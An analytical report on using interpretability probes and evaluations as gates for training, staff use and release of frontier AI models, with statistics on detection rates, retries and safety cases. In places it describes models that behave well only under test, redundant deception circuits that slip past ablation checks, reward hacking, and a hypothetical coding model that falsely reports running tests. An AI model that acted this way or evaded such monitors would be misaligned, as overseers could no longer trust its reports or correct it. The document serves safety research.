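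Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained them on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger model wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers measured how well the label predicted which words would activate the feature. In many settings, the labels did about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. An untrained network could therefore pass a gate that required only accurate feature labels.

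However, most features in random models responded to only one or a few words at every layer, while features in trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that autoencoders trained on random models may be accurately describing something simple, such as which word is present. If so, the labels are true but don't show that the model has learned the concept an auditor cares about.

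Comparison with random networks can't settle every case, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained model equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if either part is 1. An analyst who switches off B finds that A alone explains the behaviour perfectly, while one who switches off A finds the same for B.

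Redundancy could let a dangerous model pass a gate. Suppose the gate requires that switching off a suspected deception circuit leave the model's behaviour unchanged, on the grounds that an unused circuit is harmless. A model with two such circuits would pass, because when one is switched off, the other would take over. In the small example, forcing A or B to 1 exposes the mistake, but nobody knows in advance which interventions would do the same in a frontier model.

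The researchers accept exploration because it produces hypotheses. They admit that their approach can't prevent an analyst from framing the question so that a favoured explanation wins. They ask analysts to report how they framed it. Readers can then see the choice, but a company can still act on it.

### A halt rule that nobody enforced

A recent study of AI evaluations shows how easily researchers can miss or override their own rules. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models to see how far the tested models lagged behind the best ones available. Language models extracted the data from the papers, and the preregistered plan included checks that the extraction worked.

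For one check, three models from different companies extracted the same facts from a sample of 150 papers. The plan required data extraction to stop if all three agreed less than 80% of the time on any objective fact, and to resume only after the researchers had found and fixed the cause. All three gave an answer for which AI model a paper mainly evaluated in 101 papers, and they agreed in 80 of those (79.2%). Extraction continued anyway, which Gringras and Salahshoor list as a departure from the plan.

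One more agreement would have raised the rate to 0.802. The rate also depended heavily on how it was calculated. It is 0.533 if missing answers count as disagreements, and 0.851 under the registered rule of using the most capable model tested as the main model. Anyone who could choose between these calculations after seeing the results could choose the verdict.

The researchers also missed another point where their plan required them to stop. Two people had to agree on the main model with a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of at least 0.80. The actual kappa was 0.681, but the researchers' check scored whether the paper named a model at all and returned 0.896. They later changed their coding rule to match the plan but did not repeat the check with two people. In a third case, agreement on how to classify tasks was 0.692, below the required 0.75. It rose to 0.755 after they merged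 the 12 categories into 10.

These departures probably didn't change the main finding. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the frontier on a capability index, and the gap was 14.01 points when Gringras and Salahshoor used the most outdated model listed in each paper instead. The registered plan also let readers see and judge each departure. But the same people wrote the rule, calculated the result and decided whether to stop. In a frontier lab, that arrangement would have let training continue, and the public might have learned of the missed stop only after the model's release.

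### Rule changes near a decision

Companies have good reasons to revise safety rules, since they write many of them before they have experience with the models the rules will cover. One way to judge a revision is to ask whether the reason for it would be just as convincing if the model had passed under the old rule. Evidence that a test doesn't measure what it should would be just as convincing, but the prospect of a delayed launch would not, because a model that passed would face no delay.

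On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic changed its security standard for protecting model weights from theft. The revised standard no longer covered some sophisticated insiders, including employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic said it would still guard against most insider risk and would strengthen protection against highly sophisticated insiders as it prepared for ASL-4.

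That limit is defensible, because stopping a state that has recruited an employee is extremely difficult. But this was already known when Anthropic wrote the earlier version, and the company didn't cite any new discovery about the threat. The change also made the standard easier to meet just before a model had to meet it. This looks more like loosening the standard than revising it in response to new evidence.

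Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its whole scaling policy and dropped its promise to hold back a model whenever the required safeguards weren't ready. It said that evaluations had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, that governments had done little to regulate, and that no company could meet some of the highest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, also argued that stopping training while competitors carried on would help nobody.

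Anthropic learned the point about evaluations by trying to apply its policy, and that point would hold whatever any particular model scored. It supports better measurements or a wider safety margin at least as well as it supports a weaker promise. The argument about competitors concerns the disadvantages of keeping the promise. It may be sound as strategy, but it doesn't show that the old criterion was wrong about risk. Anthropic did make its case openly, so outsiders could disagree with it.

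OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* on August 18, 2026, after finding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Constantin reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI said it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The other reason for the rewrite was the break-in at Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because the company had underestimated what it could do.

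The new monitoring is a good example of justified learning, because the break-in had exposed a real gap and OpenAI responded by adding a burdensome requirement. Activation classifiers check every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI made this monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, and had already been applying it to Astra's tool use since August 7.

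This also brings an internal measurement closer to a gate than it seemed from the training guidelines alone. If alerts from the activation classifiers count as priority alerts, the run will pause when staff leave one unanswered. But people still decide what to do about an alert they have seen.

OpenAI's decision to reconsider the whole framework at that moment is harder to judge. A document written in 2023 could well be out of date, and OpenAI reduced the pressure by pausing about two weeks of reinforcement learning and holding back its largest training run. But it was rewriting the rules while it had an unreleased model that might have crossed their most serious threshold. If OpenAI judged Astra only under the new rules, nobody could tell whether it had changed the standard so that the model would pass. OpenAI could avoid that doubt by also publishing Astra's result under the old rules.

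Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and reasons for each revision, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. Numerical limits would also help, since anyone can see when a limit changes from 10% to 15%.

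## How much testing would a pass require, and does it survive retries?

To show with 95% confidence that an internal test misses fewer than 5% of flawed models, a developer would have to try it on 59 independent flawed models and catch every one. Current collections of model organisms are too small or too repetitive for that. A pass also loses much of its value if the team can try again after a failure. A flawed model that the test catches 80% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent tries. The rates in these calculations are illustrative, because nobody has measured detection or false alarm rates across frontier models.

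### What a pass means

Let p be the chance that a model is flawed before anyone tests it, which statisticians call the prior. Let d be the detection rate, the share of flawed models that the test flags, so that the miss rate is 1 − d. Let f be the false alarm rate, the share of sound models that it flags. Bayes' rule then gives

P(flawed | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

P(flawed | fail) = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f].

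If p is 5%, then 500 of 10,000 models are flawed. A test with d = 80% flags 400 of them and passes 100. If f is 5%, it also flags 475 of the 9,500 sound models and passes 9,025. About 1.1% of the models it passes are therefore flawed (100 of 9,125), as are about 46% of the models it flags (400 of 875).

The next table keeps f at 5% and changes the prior and the detection rate.

| Prior | Chance of a flaw after a pass, d = 50% | After a pass, d = 80% | After a pass, d = 95% | After a fail, d = 80% |
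|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 14% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 46% |
| 20% | 11.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 80% |
| 50% | 34% | 17% | 5.0% | 94% |

The prior matters about as much as the test. If a company starts with a 20% probability of a flaw, a pass with 80% detection lowers it only to 5%, which is where a more optimistic company would have started. There is no agreed prior for a new frontier model, so people will draw different conclusions from the same pass. A company can avoid part of this dispute by publishing the factor by which a pass changes the odds of a flaw, (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. Here the factor is 0.2/0.95 = 0.21, so a pass divides the odds by almost five, whatever they were before.

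The factor depends on both error rates. Kaur (2026) makes this point about attack success rates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a red team can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and also from 90% of safe ones, failing to get it from a new model is no evidence that the model is safe. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, argues that a 97% pass rate means little without the test's sensitivity (d). If the prior chance of a flaw is 5%, a pass lowers it to 2.2% when sensitivity is 60% and to 0.06% when sensitivity is 99%.

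*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) sets out and criticises the reasoning that a developer can make up for a poorly known detection rate by running more prompts. On this reasoning, if a misaligned coding assistant wrote insecure code at random on 1% of tasks, its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without doing so would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A clean record would then reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000.

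But this assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose one misaligned model in ten recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them. At least 10% of misaligned models would then pass however many tests the company ran, and the chance of misalignment after a clean record could never fall below 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. An internal measurement would be most useful for these models, so its detection rate on them matters more than its average rate across all misaligned models.

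### How many known cases

Researchers can estimate a detection rate only from models they already know to be flawed. Suppose the test's true miss rate is m. The chance that it catches all n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3/n approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact formula for small drug trials and warn researchers against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. Drug companies also use the rule after approval, for side effects that never appeared in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can make some of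 these side effects look more common than they are.

| Miss rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Independent cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The earlier specification for a dishonesty probe used 20 model organisms. Even if the probe met its criterion in all 20, it could fail in up to 14% of similar models.

The same formula applies to prompts when a developer wants to put an upper bound on how often one model misbehaves. Kaur calculates that if a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, that bound would be 0.57%. If the model then answered a million similar requests a day, it could still give about 5,700 harmful answers.

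### Why copies don't count

Two cases are independent if a test that catches one is no more likely to catch the other. Variants of one model organism are rarely independent. If they share a base model, a planted flaw and the training documents that describe it, they probably also share the internal trace that a probe detects. A probe that catches one variant will then tend to catch the rest, so a hundred variants may provide little more evidence than one.

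If the 56 organisms in AuditBench were independent cases, a tool that caught all of them would have a miss rate below about 5%. But they have only 14 different behaviours. If the behaviour alone determined whether the tool worked, there would be 14 independent cases and the upper bound would be 19%. The training recipe also affects detection, so the right bound is probably somewhere in between. All 56 organisms come from the same base model, so none of these bounds applies to a different one.

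Statisticians estimate the loss from such clusters with the design effect,

D = 1 + (s − 1)ρ,

where s is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of cases by D gives a rough effective sample size. With four variants of each behaviour and a correlation of 0.5, D is 2.5, so 56 organisms count as about 22 and the upper bound is around 12%. Kaur advises modelling the clusters directly when they matter, because this shortcut is only approximate.

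Evaluators also have to define what counts as a case. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many responses were harmful. The card therefore gives a rate per prompt, but users would want the rate per response. Adaptive attacks are even easier to overcount. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each after seeing the last answer, has carried out only one trial.

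The test cases also have to cover different kinds of flaw. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) explains that probes for deceptive models depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it writes. A probe may therefore miss a misaligned model that lacks this conflict. Testing more deceptive models would tighten the bound on how often the probe misses them, but it wouldn't show how often the probe misses misaligned models without the conflict.

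Measuring the false alarm rate, f, requires a separate sample of sound models. To show that f is below 5%, a company would need to test 59 independent sound models and get no alarms. Nobody can certify a frontier model as sound, so the best substitutes are probably older models with long, clean records of use. There are few of these, and many are related to one another.

### What acceptance sampling adds

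A rule that allows no misses also rejects many good tests. If a probe's true miss rate is only 1%, it has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 cases. Factories deal with the same problem through acceptance sampling. They inspect n items from a large lot and accept the lot if at most c are defective. To qualify a probe this way, a company would use n model organisms and count each one the probe misses as a defect. The chance of accepting a probe whose true miss rate is m is

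A(m) = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c,

where k is the number of misses. A plot of A against m is called the operating characteristic curve of the plan. The table compares three plans, beginning with the worked example in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*.

| True miss rate | Accepted with 52 cases and up to 3 misses | Accepted with 59 cases and no misses | Accepted with 181 cases and up to 4 misses |
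|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 55% | 96% |
| 2% | 98% | 30% | 70% |
| 5% | 74% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 22% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |

The plan with 52 cases would be far too lenient for this purpose, because more than a fifth of the time it would accept a probe that misses 10% of flawed models. The other two plans are equally likely to reject a probe that misses 5%, but the larger one is much less likely to reject a good probe. Designers usually choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve, one for the chance of rejecting something good (the producer's risk) and one for the chance of accepting something bad (the consumer's risk).

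A test's detection rate can also depend on how severe the flaw is. A probe might catch every model that flatters users half the time but none that does so occasionally. *Calibrating alignment evals* suggests planting flaws of different strengths, such as flattery in 5% to 50% of answers, and plotting how often the test detects each. It acknowledges that fine-tuning this many frontier models would be expensive.

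### Repeated looks

How repeating a test changes its error rates depends on how the team combines the results. Suppose a company checks a sound model 20 times during training and pauses at any alarm. With a 5% false alarm rate and independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a single pass is enough to proceed, retries help flawed models instead. When the test catches a flawed model 80% of the time, the model's chance of passing at least one of five independent tries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

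Checks during training are unlikely to be fully independent, because successive checkpoints share a lot. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) studied a similar problem in trials where investigators analyse all the data so far every few months. With 20 looks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is 25%, much less than the 64% for independent looks, because each analysis reuses earlier data. Investigators can keep the overall rate at 5% by requiring significance at the 0.75% level on each look, but they have to fix the number of looks in advance.

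Other rules divide the false positive risk differently across analyses. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes the Peto rule, which for a trial with five analyses sets a significance threshold of 0.1% for the first four and 5% for the last. Newer methods fix the total false positive rate and divide it among the analyses as data come in, so the analyses need not be evenly spaced. That would suit training runs, where interesting checkpoints don't arrive on a schedule.

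Stricter limits on false alarms reduce detection. To hold the overall false alarm rate at 5% over 20 independent checks, each check could have a false alarm rate of only 0.26%. If the probe's scores for sound and flawed models follow bell curves of equal width, that limit lowers detection on a single check from 80% to about 38%. A flaw present throughout the run might still trigger one of the 20 checks, but a flaw that appeared just before the last one would probably be missed. When a false alarm during training leads only to a short investigation, it may be better to accept more of them.

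For behavioural tests, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next task will reveal a type of failure not yet seen. A classic estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of tasks, so 12 such types in 1,000 tasks would suggest a chance of about 1.2%. The paper instead calculates an upper bound that remains valid however often the team checks the results and whenever it stops, so the team can keep testing until the bound drops below a limit chosen beforehand. The basic method assumes that the tasks resemble real use and that someone can recognise each failure, so it would not protect against a model that behaves well only in tests.

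### After a failure

A team whose model fails the gate can rerun the test, choose another checkpoint or train a new model. Each option has a different effect on the chance that the model that finally passes is flawed. The figures below use the same 5% prior, 80% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate as before.

| What the team does | Chance that a model which passes is flawed |
|---|---|
| Accepts the result of one test | 1.1% |
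| Reruns the test up to five times, with independent errors | 3.4% |
| Trains up to five independent models and keeps the first that passes | 1.1% |
| Trains up to five models that all share any flaw in the first | 3.4% |

Rerunning the test takes the fewest resources and is the easiest option to abuse. If the test's errors are perfectly consistent, rerunning it does little damage, because a model that fails once will fail every time, but requiring five passes is also no better than requiring one. Rerunning does the most damage when errors are independent. A company that required five passes out of five would then let through only 0.03% of flawed models, but it would also stop about 23% of sound ones.

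As in the Barr case, a rerun should replace a failure only when the team has documented an error in the test. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) adds that such errors should be rare, and that frequent ones suggest a problem with the staff or equipment. By that standard, a probe that the team blames for every third failure isn't ready to be a gate. Even when a company rejects a batch, it must investigate whether the fault affects other batches. An AI developer should likewise find out whether a flaw in one checkpoint is also in earlier models already in use.

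Choosing among checkpoints lies between a rerun and a new model, because checkpoints differ but share most of their training. Picking the checkpoint with the best result also makes it look better than it is. Suppose the true share of dishonest answers is 10% at each of ten checkpoints, and the team asks each one 500 independent questions. The typical error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the lowest of the ten results will be around 8% on average. A gate with a limit of 9% would usually pass that checkpoint. The team should therefore test its chosen checkpoint again on new questions and count only that result.

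Retraining is the most expensive option, but it can preserve the value of the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a case where only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, so out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned would pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. This would take between five and six full training runs on average, which few companies could afford at frontier scale.

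Commenters on the post objected that the ideas would probably succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them works and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. The average success rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer that keeps trying until a model passes will get an aligned one only about 35% of the time, because if none of the ideas works, it will eventually produce a misaligned model that the test misses. Anyone judging a pass therefore needs to know how many models failed before it.

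### When the measurement becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies this to training, where developers reward a proxy because they can't directly measure everything they want. At first, higher proxy scores usually go with better work. Under strong optimisation, the model moves towards unusual outputs that the proxy scores unreliably, so the score can keep rising while the work gets worse.

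An internal readout becomes such a proxy as soon as it is used in training. The 1.1% figure holds only if training did not favour flawed models that the test would miss. If training lowered the detection rate from 80% to 40%, a model that passed would have a 3.2% chance of being flawed. If flawed models passed as often as sound ones, the factor (1 − d)/(1 − f) would be 1 and the chance would stay at 5%. The post on misalignment detectors describes roughly this outcome for a test that is easy to circumvent. In its example, only about 10% of models trained to pass would be aligned, the same as with no test.

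*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training pressure can weaken a fixed detector, but a refitted probe could still detect the property afterwards. This is evidence against a blanket ban on using probes in training.

A developer can protect the gate by keeping some instruments out of training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* recommends using misalignment detectors only for validation, but in practice developers use validation results to choose what to try next, which is also optimisation. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that the division between training and validation is less clean. Some instruments are more useful in training and others in reserve, and what a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure alignment later. A company should decide before the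 run which instruments to reserve. It should also record each time someone uses one to choose a checkpoint or training setting, because each use makes the instrument less independent.

A reserved instrument has to measure something different from the training signal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training rewarded superficial features of its answers. A separate score designed to diagnose this problem relied on some of the same features as the reward. Before training, the score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, almost all answers scored close to 0.99, and almost all were wrong. Another measure, based on the structure of citations instead of their number, was too weak to be useful on its own. The test set had only 84 examples, so the result is best read as a warning. A second probe trained on the same data as the first could fail in a similar way.

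Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail on real strategic deception. The team recommends testing such tools on a different distribution. For a gate, people who didn't build the probe should supply the reserved test cases, including some with flaws the builders haven't seen.

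Even a reserved probe needs requalification when the model changes. Its weights and cut-off may stay the same, but the activations it reads change, so the detection rate measured on the previous model is out of date. Refitting the probe also invalidates its old results. A list of training changes can help a company decide when to requalify, but it doesn't reduce the sample size needed each time. If the company has only 14 independent organisms for a new model and the probe catches them all, the upper bound on its miss rate is still 19%.

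### Setting the threshold by cost

How low the chance of a flaw has to be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be that chance after all the evidence is in. Let C_F be the loss from proceeding with a flawed model and C_D the cost of needlessly delaying a sound one. Proceeding has an expected loss of q × C_F, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_D. Kaur's rule, based on standard decision theory, is to proceed only when the first is no larger than the second. This gives

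q ≤ 1/(1 + L), where L = C_F/C_D.

If a flawed release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the company should release the model only if q is at most about 1.0%. In the running example, q is 1.1% after a pass, just above that limit, so the company should hold back. If the model passed only after up to five reruns, q is 3.4%, well above the limit.

Applied in reverse, the rule also gives the amount of testing required for given costs. The table again assumes a 5% prior and a 5% false alarm rate.

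| Loss ratio L | Highest acceptable chance of a flaw | Detection rate needed | Independent cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | None, since the prior is already lower | 0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 82% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 165 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99.8% | 1,659 |

The last column is conservative because it uses the 95% upper bound on the miss rate as the true rate. But a less favourable prior would increase the number of cases required. With even prior odds, a loss ratio of 100 would require 314 cases instead of 16.

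A developer that can build 16 truly different organisms and has good grounds for a 5% prior could therefore support a pass at a loss ratio of 100. Ratios in the thousands are probably appropriate for a model that could cause a catastrophe, and no existing collection of organisms could support a pass at that level. The developer also has a conflict of interest in choosing the ratio, because it bears most of the losses from delay, while much of the damage from a flawed model would fall on other people. If it counted only its own losses, it would choose too low a ratio, so someone else should have a say in the choice before the results are known.

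Acting on a failed test requires much less agreement about how harmful a flawed release would be compared with a delay. If the chance of a flaw is 46%, waiting is the better choice when a flawed release would do more than about 1.2 times as much harm as the delay.

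## What would a working gate look like at each stage?

A working gate could use interpretability results to stop a model at any stage, but it shouldn't yet use them to approve one. Approval would have to come from a safety case that also draws on behavioural tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can access. Whoever runs the gate would need the power to refuse approval and a procedure, written in advance, for handling a model that fails. The protocol below is a hypothetical example based on published evidence. No company has adopted it, and its numbers are illustrative.

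### One protocol, three stages

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that point could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only staff were using could also tamper with its successor. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but its point about timing also applies to a company's own tests.

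| | Continued training | Staff use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the model begun to cheat its graders? | Does the model lie about its goals or past actions? | Does the model behave well only because it recognises tests? |
| Instrument | A reward-hacking probe, run on 400 fixed tasks at each scheduled checkpoint | A dishonesty probe, run on answers to 500 new questions | Steering that suppresses awareness of tests, in 300 reserved scenarios |
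| Criterion | The flagged share stays within the range predicted before the run | The probe flags at most 15 answers | The model takes no severe misaligned action |
| Evidence that the instrument is fit | It flags at most 1% of clean attempts, and at every checkpoint it still catches a reserved set of known cheats | It flags at most 2% of honest answers and catches 80% of lies in each of 29 independent model organisms | It brings back misconduct in 14 of 14 independent organisms that behave only when tested; random directions of equal strength do not |
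| Action on failure | Pause the run and investigate | Keep the model in its sealed research environment and investigate | Remove the alignment tests from the safety case; release waits for more realistic ones |
| Person responsible | The quality officer on duty can pause; only the head of the quality unit can restart | Head of the quality unit | Head of the quality unit |

The limit of 15 answers comes from the error rates of the best published probe in its best condition. If the probe flags 2% of honest answers, an honest model would average 10 flags in 500 and would exceed 15 about 5% of the time. If the probe also catches 94% of lies, a model that lied in 5% of its answers would average 33 flags and would almost never stay within the limit. The limit would be useless for a persona in which the probe detects nothing, so the company would have to repeat the instrument check for each persona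 it plans to offer.

For each measurement, the company also has to specify the complete agent under test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that a better harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reports Solaiman's warning that reproducing a test may require the model's weights. If the company changed the harness after the staff-use gate, it would need to run the gate again.

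Two past cases suggest how the protocol would perform. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would very probably have failed the release criterion, because steering brought misaligned actions back in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Anthropic could still have released it, but only after making the case for release without relying on the perfect honeypot score. Mythos 5 would probably have passed all three gates. Its attacks on real computers came in a kind of situation that nobody had thought to test, and none of these instruments would have made up for the missing test.

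### Why none of the criteria can approve a model

A stop-only criterion can halt progress when a test flags a model, but a clean result doesn't count as approval. An approving criterion lets the model through if the test finds nothing. A weak test can be useful for stopping models but nearly useless for approving them. Suppose 5% of models have a flaw, and a test catches 15% of those while also flagging 1% of sound models. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the chance that a model is flawed from 5% to 44%, which easily justifies an investigation, but a clean result lowers it only to 4.3%.

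For a stop-only criterion, the company mainly needs to know the false alarm rate and to check that the instrument is working when it is used. The miss rate can be high or even unknown, because other evidence still has to justify going ahead. To approve a model because the instrument raised no alarm, the company would need a reliable upper limit on the miss rate for the flaws that its other tests overlook, and no interpretability method yet has one.

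Each stop-only criterion adds false alarms. If each of the three gates independently stopped 5% of sound models, about 14% of sound models would be stopped at least once. After a probe has raised no alarm on ten models, a committee may also start to treat that result as a reason to approve the next one. The protocol would therefore record the result as "no stop" instead of "pass".

### Inside a safety case

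A safety case for release might rest on three claims:

1. In tests that resemble real use, the model almost never takes a severe misaligned action.
2. It would behave the same way if it did not suspect a test.
3. If it misbehaved anyway, monitors and access limits would contain the damage.

The steering result is a test of claim 2. If steering brings misconduct back, claim 2 fails, claim 1 loses most of its value as evidence, and the company has to rely on containment. If it doesn't, the company has tried to refute claim 2 and failed. How reassuring that is depends on how likely steering was to bring misconduct back if claim 2 were false. Positive support for claim 2 has to come from elsewhere, such as a comparison of the model's behaviour in tests and in monitored use. Anthropic's 2024 sketch relied far more on interpretability, because its main evidence that the model was safe was the absence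 of deceptive reasoning.

Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step in the argument. In a good safety case, the company lists the defeaters and explains how it checked each one.

| Defeater of the steering result | Check |
|---|---|
| The direction represents something other than awareness of tests | Steer models that are known to behave the same in tests and in use; their conduct should not change |
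| The model also recognises tests in a way the direction does not cover | Try the method on organisms built by outsiders to recognise tests by different cues |
| Steering damaged the model's reasoning | Give the steered model ordinary tasks, and compare it with models steered in matched random directions |
| Training has weakened the direction without removing the awareness | Use a reserved instrument that played no part in training |
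| The scenarios leave out the situation that matters | No complete check exists; add scenarios after every incident |

The first and third defeaters could explain away an alarm, while the others undermine a reassuring result. A team under pressure to launch would look much harder for reasons to dismiss an alarm, so the protocol has to require checks for both kinds of defeater.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say safety cases should identify and defend their "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the decision at hand. The most important one in an interpretability case is the assumption that planted flaws behave like natural ones. That may be true enough for deciding when to investigate, but it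 is a poor basis for releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

Barrett and colleagues tried their approach on a fictional company that wants a frontier AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The danger is that the agent is scheming. The company's case includes a claim that it could take the agent down, and the researchers challenge its timing. People might respond too slowly after detecting a problem, the agent might become more capable while the claim was still in force, and code it had written might already be in products that customers own. The last point applies to any gate that comes before staff use a model, because the company may have to trace and check everything the model wrote before it failed.

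### Lodging, amending and overriding

Before the run starts, the company would file the protocol with an outside party, such as a government institute or an evaluator, which would record the date. The test questions have to stay secret, since a model could learn them in training, so the company could publish a cryptographic hash of them instead. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Once the questions became public, anyone could use the hash to check that they hadn't changed.

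Anyone could propose an amendment, but the quality unit would decide, and the outside party would receive the new version and the reason for it. Once anyone had seen a model's results, amendments would apply only to the next model, unless the test itself was proven faulty. In that case the company would fix the test and report the result under both versions.

A company may sometimes have a good reason to go ahead after a model fails a gate, for instance if it urgently needs the model to defend against an attack. Only a board committee could authorise this. It would publish the criterion, the result, its reasons, the extra safeguards and the permission's expiry date. The committee could withhold some details for security reasons, but never the fact that an override had happened. No lab publishes such a record, and a company might dislike it because it would make repeated overrides obvious.

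### Investigating before retesting

Drug makers have a detailed procedure for handling test results outside the acceptance criteria, known as out-of-specification results. The FDA first finalised its guidance on these results in 2006, eight years after issuing the draft. *FDA's new guidance for industry* (Pharmaceutical Technology Europe, 2007) connects the guidance to the Barr Laboratories case and the practice of retesting a batch until it passes.

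The investigation begins in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the prepared samples so that investigators can test possible causes on the same material. A supervisor discusses the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, checks the calculations for unauthorised changes and confirms that the instruments and reference standards worked. According to FDA, the supervisor should have no preconceived idea of the cause. An analyst who notices an obvious mistake, such as a spilled sample, should record it at once and stop the test. Finishing it would let the analyst use the result to decide whether the mistake mattered.

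If the laboratory finds no clear error, the company's quality unit leads a full investigation under an existing procedure. It reviews how the batch was made, whether the problem has happened before and whether batches already on sale could be affected. As in the Barr case, the company cannot blame the test without a proven laboratory error. If the product or process itself is badly designed, the company has to redesign it.

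### One failed result, from alarm to decision

Suppose a new coding model reaches the staff-use gate and the probe flags 31 of its 500 answers, about twice the limit. Subtracting the expected false alarms suggests that about 4.6% of the answers are lies:

(31/500 − 0.02) / 0.92 = 0.046.

A product manager notes that this is below 5% and suggests letting the model through. But the protocol's limit is 15 flags, and it is too late to change it, so the model stays in its research environment.

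**Days 1–2.** The interpretability team keeps the saved activations and checks its work. It confirms that it used the correct layer, model version and cut-off, and that the probe still catches the reserved set of known lies. Someone notices that eight of the flags came from questions about fiction, where the probe might be unreliable, but the team had tested it on fiction beforehand and found few false alarms. Without a proven error, the failure stands. If the team had found that it had read the wrong layer, it could have discarded the result and tested once more with new questions.

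The quality unit takes over for days 3–8. Its reviewers read the 31 flagged answers mixed with 31 others, without knowing which are which, and compare the model's statements with its tool logs. In 22 of the flagged answers and one of the others, the model says it ran software tests that it never ran. The reviewers can confirm this from the logs without interpreting the model's activations.

**Days 9–11.** The reviewers search the training record and find an environment that rewarded the model for reporting successful tests without checking that it had run them. The earlier gate missed this because its probe covered the model's attempts at tasks but not its final reports. An older model that staff already use was trained in the same environment. It makes the same false reports, but less often, so the company limits it to work where software checks the logs automatically.

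The head of the quality unit rejects the model. The training team repairs the grader, goes back to the last checkpoint before the faulty environment and trains again. It rewards reports that match the logs and leaves the probe's score out of training, so the probe can still serve as a test. The new model goes through every gate again with new questions, and the company discloses in the safety case that an earlier version failed. The company also proposes an amendment that would add final reports to the checkpoint tests for its next model.

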